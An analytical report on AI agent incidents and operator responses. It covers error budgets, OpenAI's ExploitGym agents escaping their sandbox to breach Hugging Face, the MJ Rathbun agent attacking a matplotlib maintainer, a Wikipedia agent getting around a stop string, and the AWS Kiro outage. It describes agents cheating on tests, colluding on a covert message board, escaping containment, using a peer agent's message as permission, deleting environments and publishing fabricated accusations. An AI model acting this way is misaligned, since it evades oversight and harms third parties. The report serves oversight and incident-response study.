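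A company's accounts can also leave out harm to other people. The company might cut its own loss from $30,000 to $3,000 through better backups or by leaving the other $27,000 with its customers. Its margin would be $3.70 a task either way. If customers bore the $27,000 and the error rate then doubled, the company would still make $3.40 a task, but it and its customers together would lose $2 a task. PocketOS's customers bore much of the harm from its deletion, and the gym member had no dealings with the agent's operator at all. An operator should at least include other people's losses in the sum. Even then, a positive total doesn't settle whether the operator may impose a risk on someone who gets nothing from the agent.

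The assumption that errors are independent is the one most likely to fail unnoticed. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests coding agents while their surroundings change partway through a task. All 17 systems, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models of autumn 2026, scored zero when a tool or its permissions changed. They also scored zero when the evidence they had gathered went out of date. Strict scoring may partly explain these results, but they suggest that very different agents share some weaknesses. If so, having an agent from another supplier check the work gives less protection than it seems to.

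Copies of one agent have even more in common. Suppose the maintenance agent's deletions come in batches of ten, perhaps because a software update makes every copy err on the same morning. The average is still one deletion in 10,000 tasks. The chance of any deletion in a 30-day period falls from 78% to 14%, but each batch costs $300,000. Showing that the average is below one in 10,000 now takes about 300,000 tasks without a deletion, or 600 days. And if the agent did all those tasks before the update, they are weak evidence of what will happen after it.

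### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, allows for a set amount of failure, called an error budget. If a team's target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%. The team can keep releasing changes until the budget runs out, and then it slows down and works on reliability. *Energy as a Service-Level Objective* (2026) describes the purpose as "to balance the pace of change with system reliability". This purpose makes error budgets a more natural fit for agents than intrusion response.

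*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The budget is one minus the target, multiplied by the number of decisions, and it covers policy breaches and actions outside the agent's remit as well as ordinary failures. The agent gets more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains, and more of its work goes to human reviewers as the budget runs down.

This should work well for the airline's refund agent, because most of its errors are cheap to correct and there are enough of them to show a trend. At a thousand requests a day and a target of 99.5% correct answers, the airline can tolerate about 150 wrong answers in 30 days. If the agent has made 140 by the middle of the month, something has probably changed, and the airline can investigate before the damage grows.

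The budget is a much worse fit for rare, severe errors. With a target of 99.99%, the maintenance agent has a budget of 1.5 deletions in 30 days. An agent performing exactly on target will exceed that budget, by making two or more deletions, in 44% of those periods. An agent twice as bad will stay within it in 20% of them. The operator would often restrict a satisfactory agent and would sometimes give more autonomy to a dangerous one. The company will also have lost one or two databases before the operator can detect a problem from the budget.

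Giving severe errors more weight could help, but the weights have to match the losses. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget of 5 per 1,000 requests for customer-facing systems, with a critical failure counting as 3 and a medium one as 1. On those numbers alone, an agent handling 500 requests a day could have one critical failure and two medium ones every two days without exceeding the budget. If a medium failure costs $30 and a deletion costs $30,000, the deletion should count a thousand times as much.

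Keeping severe errors out of the budget is safer. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing starts, with no combined score. An operator could do the same with a live agent by using a budget only for minor, reversible errors and stopping to investigate after every severe one.

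Even so, the operator learns nothing about disasters until one happens. Near misses, events that could readily have caused an incident but did not, give an earlier warning because they are more common. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* describes a guard that a developer installed to check an agent's commands before they run. Across 74 sessions in under four weeks, it blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete a folder and everything inside it, and all four attempts to overwrite a project's shared history by force. An operator would notice if those numbers doubled, probably long before it lost a database. Many of the blocked commands may have been harmless, since programmers often delete folders, so someone should check a sample to see which would have destroyed anything important.

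## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: one incident, two responders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Each company began its response without knowing about the other's. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, but OpenAI had started them itself for work it wanted done.

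The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without its products' safeguards to see how much its models could do at most. The company intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the internet. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, but a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat on the test and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help.

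### Two warnings, an outage and a patch

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared service meant only to supply software packages. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

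The staff correctly identified whose agents these were, which may have made the activity look less serious, since agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers. But agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service the day before, and they kept using it until July 4, when their traffic overloaded the service and it failed.

On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of a compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the flaw the agents had used, stopped giving new jobs a shared credential, and had a rebuilt service running less than six hours after opening a security incident. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the service's developer. This would have been a quick and competent response to an outsider.

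OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the deletion of the agents' messages as a side effect of the rebuild, although Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists it among OpenAI's steps. The leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, so they had no reason to ask whether the agents would build another board.

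OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet again. By that afternoon, the agents had a new message board.

### Why the activity came back

The repairs had some effect, since the first attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed. The agents then found other weaknesses, including some that nobody had known about. OpenAI had closed one route without changing anything that made the agents look for routes.

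The test itself was part of the cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

Training had also encouraged this behaviour. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the prototype. OpenAI had also trained the prototype while the first message board was in use. Revoking credentials could not undo the effects of training, and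 the agents that started work after the rebuild were new copies with the same tendencies.

The number of agents made another escape likely. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in this round of testing. If 20,000 agents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a new way out, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Another patch that halved each agent's chance would only lower this to 63%. One escape was also enough to cause a much larger problem, because the successful agent could tell the others how to follow.

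Changing how the agents ran might have achieved far more. After the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. If each agent's chance of escape fell by the same factor, to one in a million, the chance of any escape among 20,000 agents would be about 2%. But OpenAI had left out the usual protections on purpose, and restoring them might have made the test a poorer measure of how dangerous the models could be.

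OpenAI could instead have isolated the test environment better. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a major failure of security operations. Every agent could reach a shared service that had network access, although security engineers have long designed test environments on the assumption that something will break out. This is a strong argument against the July 5 repair, which patched the shared service but left it in place. OpenAI removed the service from that environment two weeks later, and doing so from the start would have been safer.

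Isolation doesn't remove the agents' reasons for trying to get out, though. The researchers cited in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents, and OpenAI's findings on tasks and training support that doubt. An operator that relies only on isolation can't leave any gaps, because thousands of agents are looking for one.

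### Hugging Face treats the agents as intruders

The agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday, July 11. Later that day they began running commands there, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several server clusters. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security signals, detected a pattern that revealed the break-in.

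Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, removed their footholds and rebuilt the affected servers. It replaced the credentials the agents had reached and began replacing others as a precaution. It also brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then, it had also changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

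At that point, Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the agents or who had launched them. It could still respond well, because most of the assumptions behind intrusion response were true from its side.

| Assumption | For Hugging Face | For OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The actor has no rightful business there | The agents were outsiders | OpenAI had launched the agents and given them credentials |
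| Excluding the actor costs nothing | The company wanted no work from them | Stopping them also stopped tests that OpenAI needed |
| Removing the actor removes the cause | Its own systems were clean, but more agents could come | New copies had the same tasks and training |
| Closing the route solves the problem | The repairs also kept out anyone else who might try it | The agents found another route within two days |

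The third assumption was the weak one for Hugging Face. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, which summarises the company's forensic account, describes agents regaining access each time defenders closed a path. Wijk and colleagues add that many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of July 12. The attack may have faded partly because the agents ran out of time. Hugging Face could clean up its own systems but had to rely on OpenAI to stop launching agents.

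Hugging Face also needed AI to investigate the log of more than 17,000 events that the agents had left. The company used other agents, which took hours rather than days to reconstruct what had happened. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. An operator investigating its own agents may need one for the same reason.

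### OpenAI discovers whose agents they were

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving accounts on the shared service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained root access (full control) on a server in OpenAI's research environment.

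Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had been using for storage, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's shared service. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

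On July 19, agents in a separate test run, using a different internal model from the prototype, found access material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. Shutting down only the prototype would have left that material in place for other agents to find. Responders should therefore search for what an agent has left behind as thoroughly as they would after an intrusion, and check whether other agents have the same tendencies.

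OpenAI's second response went much further than its first. It blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every job using the prototype's model family and had locked away the weights, the files that contain a trained model. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. A company that wants to withdraw a model has to know where every copy is, and OpenAI had missed one version, which it later found still running and shut down on July 29.

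OpenAI also changed how it restarted work. On July 7, it had resumed cybersecurity tests as soon as the repairs were in place. This time, it decided separately whether to restart each type of work, and set conditions on network access, instructions, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even the less risky cybersecurity tests. This approach suits agents better than restarting all work at once, because the same model can be acceptable for one job and too dangerous for another.

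These measures slowed OpenAI's research. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". By mid-August it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The delays were partly due to the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model, so the incident doesn't account for all of the lost time. Other developers may face similar delays, since Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had also breached real systems during testing.

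### Contain first, then classify before restarting

Responders often can't tell at first whether they are looking at an agent's error or an attacker's work. Even when they can, knowing who launched an agent doesn't tell them whether it is safe to leave running. OpenAI's staff correctly identified the agents as their own on June 27 and let them continue. Hugging Face made the better decision by shutting the agents out, although it couldn't identify them.

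The usual argument for containing first is that a needless pause costs much less than a missed attack. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in lost work and an escape costs $2 million. If pausing would prevent the escape, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. No responder can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance in the first few minutes, so in practice the argument means pausing unless there is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

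False alarms make the policy more expensive. With 50 such alerts a month, one of them real, pausing every time would cost $1 million to avoid a loss of $2 million. If responders could correctly dismiss 45 of the false alarms before pausing anything, pausing for the remaining five alerts would cost $100,000. Much of the policy's value therefore comes from good logs and people who can read them quickly.

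Under OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts, staff who receive one have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. On June 27, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Applied to the July 19 alert, the rule would have called for a pause at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

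OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which a model checks other models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left staff ample time to pause the agents. But OpenAI has improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so they might do less well on the next one.

How much disruption a pause causes depends on the agent's job. At a thousand requests a day, a half-hour pause would put the airline's refund agent about 20 requests behind, and few passengers would notice. A pause would be much harder to justify for an agent that people rely on minute by minute. Its operator could prepare a partial stop instead, such as letting the agent keep reading and drafting while a person carries out each action. Staff who get too many alerts may also start dismissing them by reflex, as people do with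 approval requests.

Acting as if under attack also means keeping evidence. OpenAI's responders had preserved the files that linked the two companies' investigations. If they had wiped everything the agents touched, they would have contained the damage just as well but might have taken much longer to learn that another company was involved.

Responders can wait until the harm has stopped to classify an incident, but they have to classify it before the restart. If it was a compromise, they need to know that they have shut out the attacker, but if it was an agent error, they need to know what will be different when the agent runs again. On July 7, OpenAI could have answered that the shared service was safer, but the tasks, the training and the models were the same.

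### How far this was from an ordinary mistake

The incident meets the definition of an agent error because neither OpenAI nor an attacker told the agents to break into Hugging Face. In most other respects it was unlike the deletion at PocketOS, where one agent sent one wrong command and later said it had guessed that only test data would be affected. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board over several days in the Hugging Face incident, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues, the outside researchers who examined the agents' records, found that agents realised the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway.

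Many of the models seem to have considered their work cheating, judging by the reasoning that OpenAI published in August, though Forlini had suggested in July that they might not have. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against its goal. However, the agents don't seem to have wanted to cause damage. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever an agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, the agent asked only for a simulation. Some agents refused to take part.

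Most of the agents had already got the correct test answers by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so attacking Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores.

Because of this persistence, an agent may respond to a blocked command by trying another way to reach its goal. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake doesn't look for another way to delete it when that command is blocked. For a persistent agent, the error rate measured before a repair is a poor guide to what will happen afterwards, because the agent's behaviour depends partly on the defences it meets.

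The message board also made error hard to distinguish from compromise. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The message had the same effect as an attacker's planted instruction, although no attacker had written it. OpenAI's responders therefore had to close a channel, as they would after a compromise, and also correct a tendency in the models themselves. The company's new training is meant to address both by rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

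Shutting down the prototype was a reasonable response to such persistent behaviour, and no customers depended on it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and its agents had copied private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI kept that model available to customers, but the safeguards it had switched off for the test were active.

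## Banning an agent's account: the matplotlib case

Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents, but only OpenAI could stop launching them. Volunteers who maintain free software also can't stop an operator from launching agents, and they often don't know who the operator is. One of these volunteers, Scott Shambaugh, helps run Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, he closed a pull request (a proposed change to the code) from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun on GitHub, which hosts the project. The agent then published an attack on him.

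In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes closing the request as routine, because Matplotlib required every change to involve a human who understood the code. The agent had also picked a task meant for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself, so that a new programmer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway.

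The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then wrote about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and invented some of the details. It later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent went on submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then had to withdraw an article about the dispute because it attributed quotes to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

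The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and later came forward anonymously. They had set it up with OpenClaw, free software for running autonomous agents, as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they didn't order the attack or read it before it went online. The agent's instructions called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit these instructions, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down had appeared.

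Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, faster than a person could have done the research. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the only logs are of activity on GitHub. On the most likely account, the attack was an agent error, but if the operator directed it, it was harassment carried out with an agent.

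### What the project and GitHub did

Matplotlib could have banned the account or reported it to GitHub. Shambaugh could also have blocked the account personally. According to *Policy discussion about blocking others on Github* (jplab, 2024), a personal block stops an account from commenting on the blocker's issues and pull requests, but not on anyone else's.

Shambaugh replied in the thread that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down and asked GitHub not to delete the account. The agent soon stopped. One of its last posts had "Before The Lights Go Out" in its title, which suggests the operator switched it off.

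Keeping the account preserved the evidence. Shambaugh used GitHub's public data to reconstruct the 59 hours of activity. He had also asked anyone claiming to be the operator to prove it by posting a code from one of the agent's accounts, which would have been difficult if GitHub had deleted the accounts.

Matplotlib has since written down how its moderators should handle bans. Under its *Community management guide*, moderators normally warn a user, then ban them temporarily (for a week by default), and only then ban them permanently. They can skip these steps if the user is an agent or bot. The earlier guide had no section on moderation.

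### What a ban leaves in place

A ban on Rathbun's GitHub account would have removed very little of the agent.

| Part of the agent | In Rathbun's case | After a ban on the account |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One GitHub account | Closed, but the operator can open another |
| Model | Several models from several companies | Still available |
| Instructions | A text file, SOUL.md | Unchanged and easy to copy |
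| Memory | Files that the agent reads in each session | Unchanged, unless the agent records the ban |
| Tools | OpenClaw, scheduled reminders, GitHub's command-line tool | Ready to use with a new account |
| Operator | An anonymous person | Free to start again |

A ban by GitHub would still have done more than a ban by Matplotlib. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool for its blog as well as its code, so losing the account would have interrupted both. Matplotlib could only have banned the agent from its own project, and the agent published the attack elsewhere.

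The companies that supplied the models couldn't have done much either. The operator switched between models from different companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, and any company that cut it off would have removed only one of several models. Some OpenClaw agents use open models running on personal computers, and no company can withdraw those models.

### Wikipedia blocks an agent

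A month later, Wikipedia's volunteer editors did ban an agent. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent, Tom, began editing in early March 2026 and created several articles. Editors who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. When they raised this, Tom disclosed that it was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw.

One editor then posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding, and Tom stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account indefinitely because Tom had been running bot scripts without approval, as Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* explains.

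Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct. When the editor who had blocked Tom asked on that page what it was for, Tom answered at length and named its alleged operator. Someone posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. Tom wrote a formal complaint about that editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and asked others to file it because Tom couldn't. Editors then blocked Tom from the talk page too. Tom moved to its own blog and to Moltbook, a social network for agents. One of its posts ends "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

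The operator had caused the string to fail. An editor found evidence in the public record of code changes that the operator had altered the agent's code between the two attempts. Unlike the block, the string acted on the model, but the operator controlled how text reached the model. The block did stop Tom's edits to Wikipedia, which was what the editors needed.

### Whether anyone learns from a ban

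A banned person remembers the ban and may behave better elsewhere. Rathbun's instructions describe it as waking up "fresh" in each session, with files as its only memory. A ban can therefore affect its later behaviour only if a record of it gets into those files or the operator changes something.

The agent may also record the wrong lesson. After Shambaugh closed its request, Rathbun published a list of lessons that included "Fight back". Tom called its block fair but kept complaining about the editors. Rathbun later apologised and attacked nobody else, so something may have corrected its behaviour. But the operator had also told it to "act more professional", so the maintainers' disapproval may have played no part in the change.

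In a later comment, Rathbun asked what an operator can do to correct an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", meaning a line in its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused, and it was wrong about the options. The operator could have required approval before the agent published to the blog, revoked its access, or switched it off. Any of these would have been more reliable than telling the agent to be professional.

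Operators can learn from a ban, but not always what the host hopes. Tom's operator apparently learned how to get around the string. Rathbun's operator let the agent continue for six days, and Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. An anonymous operator who is banned loses an account and perhaps some time. A ban might deter someone whose name or job is attached to the agent, or who needs access to that site.

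### When new names are free

Bans on people have the same weakness when they can freely take a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied the consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a model of an online community. In each round, members meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, neither gets any. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

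If names are permanent, members can deter cheating by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. The offender then loses 2 points, more than the 1 point gained by cheating. But if members can change names freely, the offender comes back as a newcomer. The community could stop cooperating after any offence, but then a single mistyped key would end cooperation for everyone.

Making newcomers "pay their dues" does work. They have to cooperate with established members, who cheat them just often enough to cancel out the gain from cheating and starting again as a newcomer. The average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α) points per round, where α is the share of members who leave and are replaced each round. With 10% turnover, that is about 0.95 points instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest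 newcomers bear the loss because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

A group has to penalize members who cheat by accident too, because otherwise deliberate cheats would say they had made a mistake. Matplotlib's maintainers had a similar problem when Rathbun's operator said the attack was unintended, because they couldn't check whether that was true.

Friedman and Resnick's argument about people applies only in part to agents. An agent can easily get a new name. Shambaugh notes that Moltbook requires only an unverified X account, and that anyone can run OpenClaw without registering. But dues deter only someone who considers the burden of starting again, and that is normally the agent's operator. Dues would also fall on the human beginners for whom Matplotlib had set the task aside.

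An entry fee would let members trust newcomers, but it is hard to set. With 10% turnover, a member who always cooperates can expect about 10 points before leaving. If rich members care a hundredth as much about money as poor ones do, a fee that deters the rich from cheating would cost a poor member the equivalent of about 111 points, so the poor would stay away.

Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is asking, then certifies the identifier without seeing it, so members stay anonymous but can't shed a bad record. An agent can be copied endlessly, so the identifier would have to belong to its operator. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and would require platforms to enforce this. Operators would have less privacy than under Friedman and Resnick's scheme,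 but a victim could find the person responsible.

### Accounts, operators and whole classes of work

A host that can't rely on traceable identities still has a choice about what to ban.

| What the host bans | What it has to recognise | Who gets past it | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | A single offender | The same operator under a new name | Very little |
| An operator | The person behind the agent | Anyone who stays anonymous | That person's useful work |
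| A class of contributions | Work done by agents | Agents that pass for people | Good work by agents |

Banning an operator is the most precise of these, because it covers every account and model that person uses, but it is often impossible. Nobody has publicly identified Rathbun's operator. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) names Tom's operator, a company's chief technology officer. But Wikipedia's strict rules against revealing a user's identity made it awkward for editors to act on a name that the agent had volunteered and might have invented. A professional body has an easier job because it knows its members. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if agents began taking actuaries' exams for them, the profession would soon identify and discipline the people responsible.

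Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* forbids agents from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting, though people may use AI to understand the code or get ideas. A maintainer who recognises an agent can close its pull request without judging the code or finding the operator.

By contrast, Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*, for contributors to the language itself, let maintainers close unproductive submissions whether or not AI was involved, and block contributors who keep sending them. This treats a careful agent and a careless person more fairly. But volunteers have to read several bad submissions before they can block anyone, and they have to start over with each new account.

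For a volunteer project, the class ban is the better choice at present. Matplotlib's stated reason is its "limited core developer capacity", and Rathbun could work through the night while its reviewers had jobs and needed sleep. Maintainers who teach a beginner may gain a long-term contributor, but the same effort is wasted on an agent that won't remember it. The project also never asked for the agent's work, so it loses little by refusing it. If nobody can reach the operator, a ban may be the host's only option.

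Agents that hide what they are will still get through. Days after Tom's dispute, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, which had been editing through other people's home internet connections and ignoring warnings. They blocked it too, but one editor thought almost anyone in the discussion could build an agent that would go unnoticed. Moderators will also sometimes mistake a person for an agent, so Matplotlib's appeal process is worth keeping even when bans are immediate.

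### Dropping a product after one error

An operator can also ban an agent by dropping it after one bad error, but the cause of the error may remain. Rathbun's operator repeatedly changed models but kept the same persona and loose supervision. At PocketOS, a different coding agent could have found the same unprotected token.

The replacement's error rate is also hard to judge from a short trial. Say the airline's refund agent has sent money to the wrong person ten times in 100,000 requests. An agent that makes this error five times as often would still have about a 61% chance of getting through a trial of 1,000 requests without making it. The airline would also have to find out which fare classes the new agent misreads and which checks catch its mistakes.

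The airline still receives a thousand refund requests a day. If it withdraws the agent without providing another way to handle them, staff with a growing backlog may paste passengers' messages into chatbots on their own phones. The airline would then have no logs of the prompts or replies, and no way to revoke the chatbots' access. It might well see fewer reported errors only because nobody was recording them.

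Dropping the product is sometimes right, for example when the developer refuses to fix a serious fault, the product doesn't let the operator limit what it can do, or a replacement does better on the same work. To test a replacement, the airline could run both agents on a few thousand past requests, including the ones that went wrong, with neither able to send money. Until it has the results, it could let the old agent prepare refunds and have a person approve each payment.

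## The AWS outage of December 2025: who answers for an agent's error

A person who approves an agent's actions, or decides it can act alone, may also take the blame when something goes wrong. Amazon and some of its employees disagreed about the blame for an outage in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business.

In February 2026, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their users and gave them the same permissions. Such changes would normally have needed a second person's approval,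 but the engineers involved hadn't needed it.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. According to GeekWire, that region was in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't give its own figure for the length, and had received no customer inquiries about it.

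The employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of the company.

### The safeguards, and a disputed rule

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers access by an agent. If an engineer can get a peer's approval for access and then let an agent use it, nobody reviews what the agent does.

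Accounts conflict on whether Amazon introduced a further rule requiring senior approval of AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had been down for nearly six hours, the Financial Times reported on a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports Amazon's reply that they do not need this approval. Amazon also published a denial of any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Both accounts could be true if Treadwell proposed the rule and Amazon never adopted it, but neither side has said so.

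Amazon says that only one of the recent retail outages involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

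If Amazon's account is right, senior sign-off might not have prevented the wiki incident. A reviewer looking for AI-written code would have found none, because the error reached the system through an engineer who believed it. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to ask where the engineer's information came from.

### What "user error" and "AI error" leave out

Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer in the December case had "broader permissions than expected". It didn't say who had set up the engineer's role, who expected it to be narrower, or why nobody had noticed. An engineer can use a role without knowing that it's too broad. "User error" therefore covers at least two decisions, how to configure the role and whether to let Kiro use it, and the user may have made only the second.

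Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, unless the user changes this default. The broad role therefore doesn't fully explain the deletion, because someone must also have either approved it or turned the requests off. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off, but Amazon hasn't published the details.

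The label "AI error" is also incomplete. If nobody told Kiro to delete the environment, the deletion was an agent error, however badly someone had configured the role. But the label suggests that the remedy is a better model, which could still delete the wrong thing if it had the same permissions. Amazon sensibly fixed the access and approval rules, a response that fits a fault in the system better than one engineer's mistake.

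Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Gizmodo answers that an agent made the error, even if a person could have. Neither point settles the matter, which depends on whether a person using the same role could also have skipped the second approval. If so, the access controls were at fault whoever used them. If only changes made through Kiro escaped approval, Amazon had given its agent more freedom than its engineers.

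Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studies how people assign responsibility after accidents in highly automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation, "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, puts it. (Elish's "operator" is the person at the controls, not the organisation that runs an agent.)

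The December case partly fits. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation, and the engineer was the nearest human. But Amazon didn't name the engineer, and neither account says that it punished anyone. In its March statement, Amazon also put some of the blame on its own systems, which had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have".

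### Blameless review and just culture

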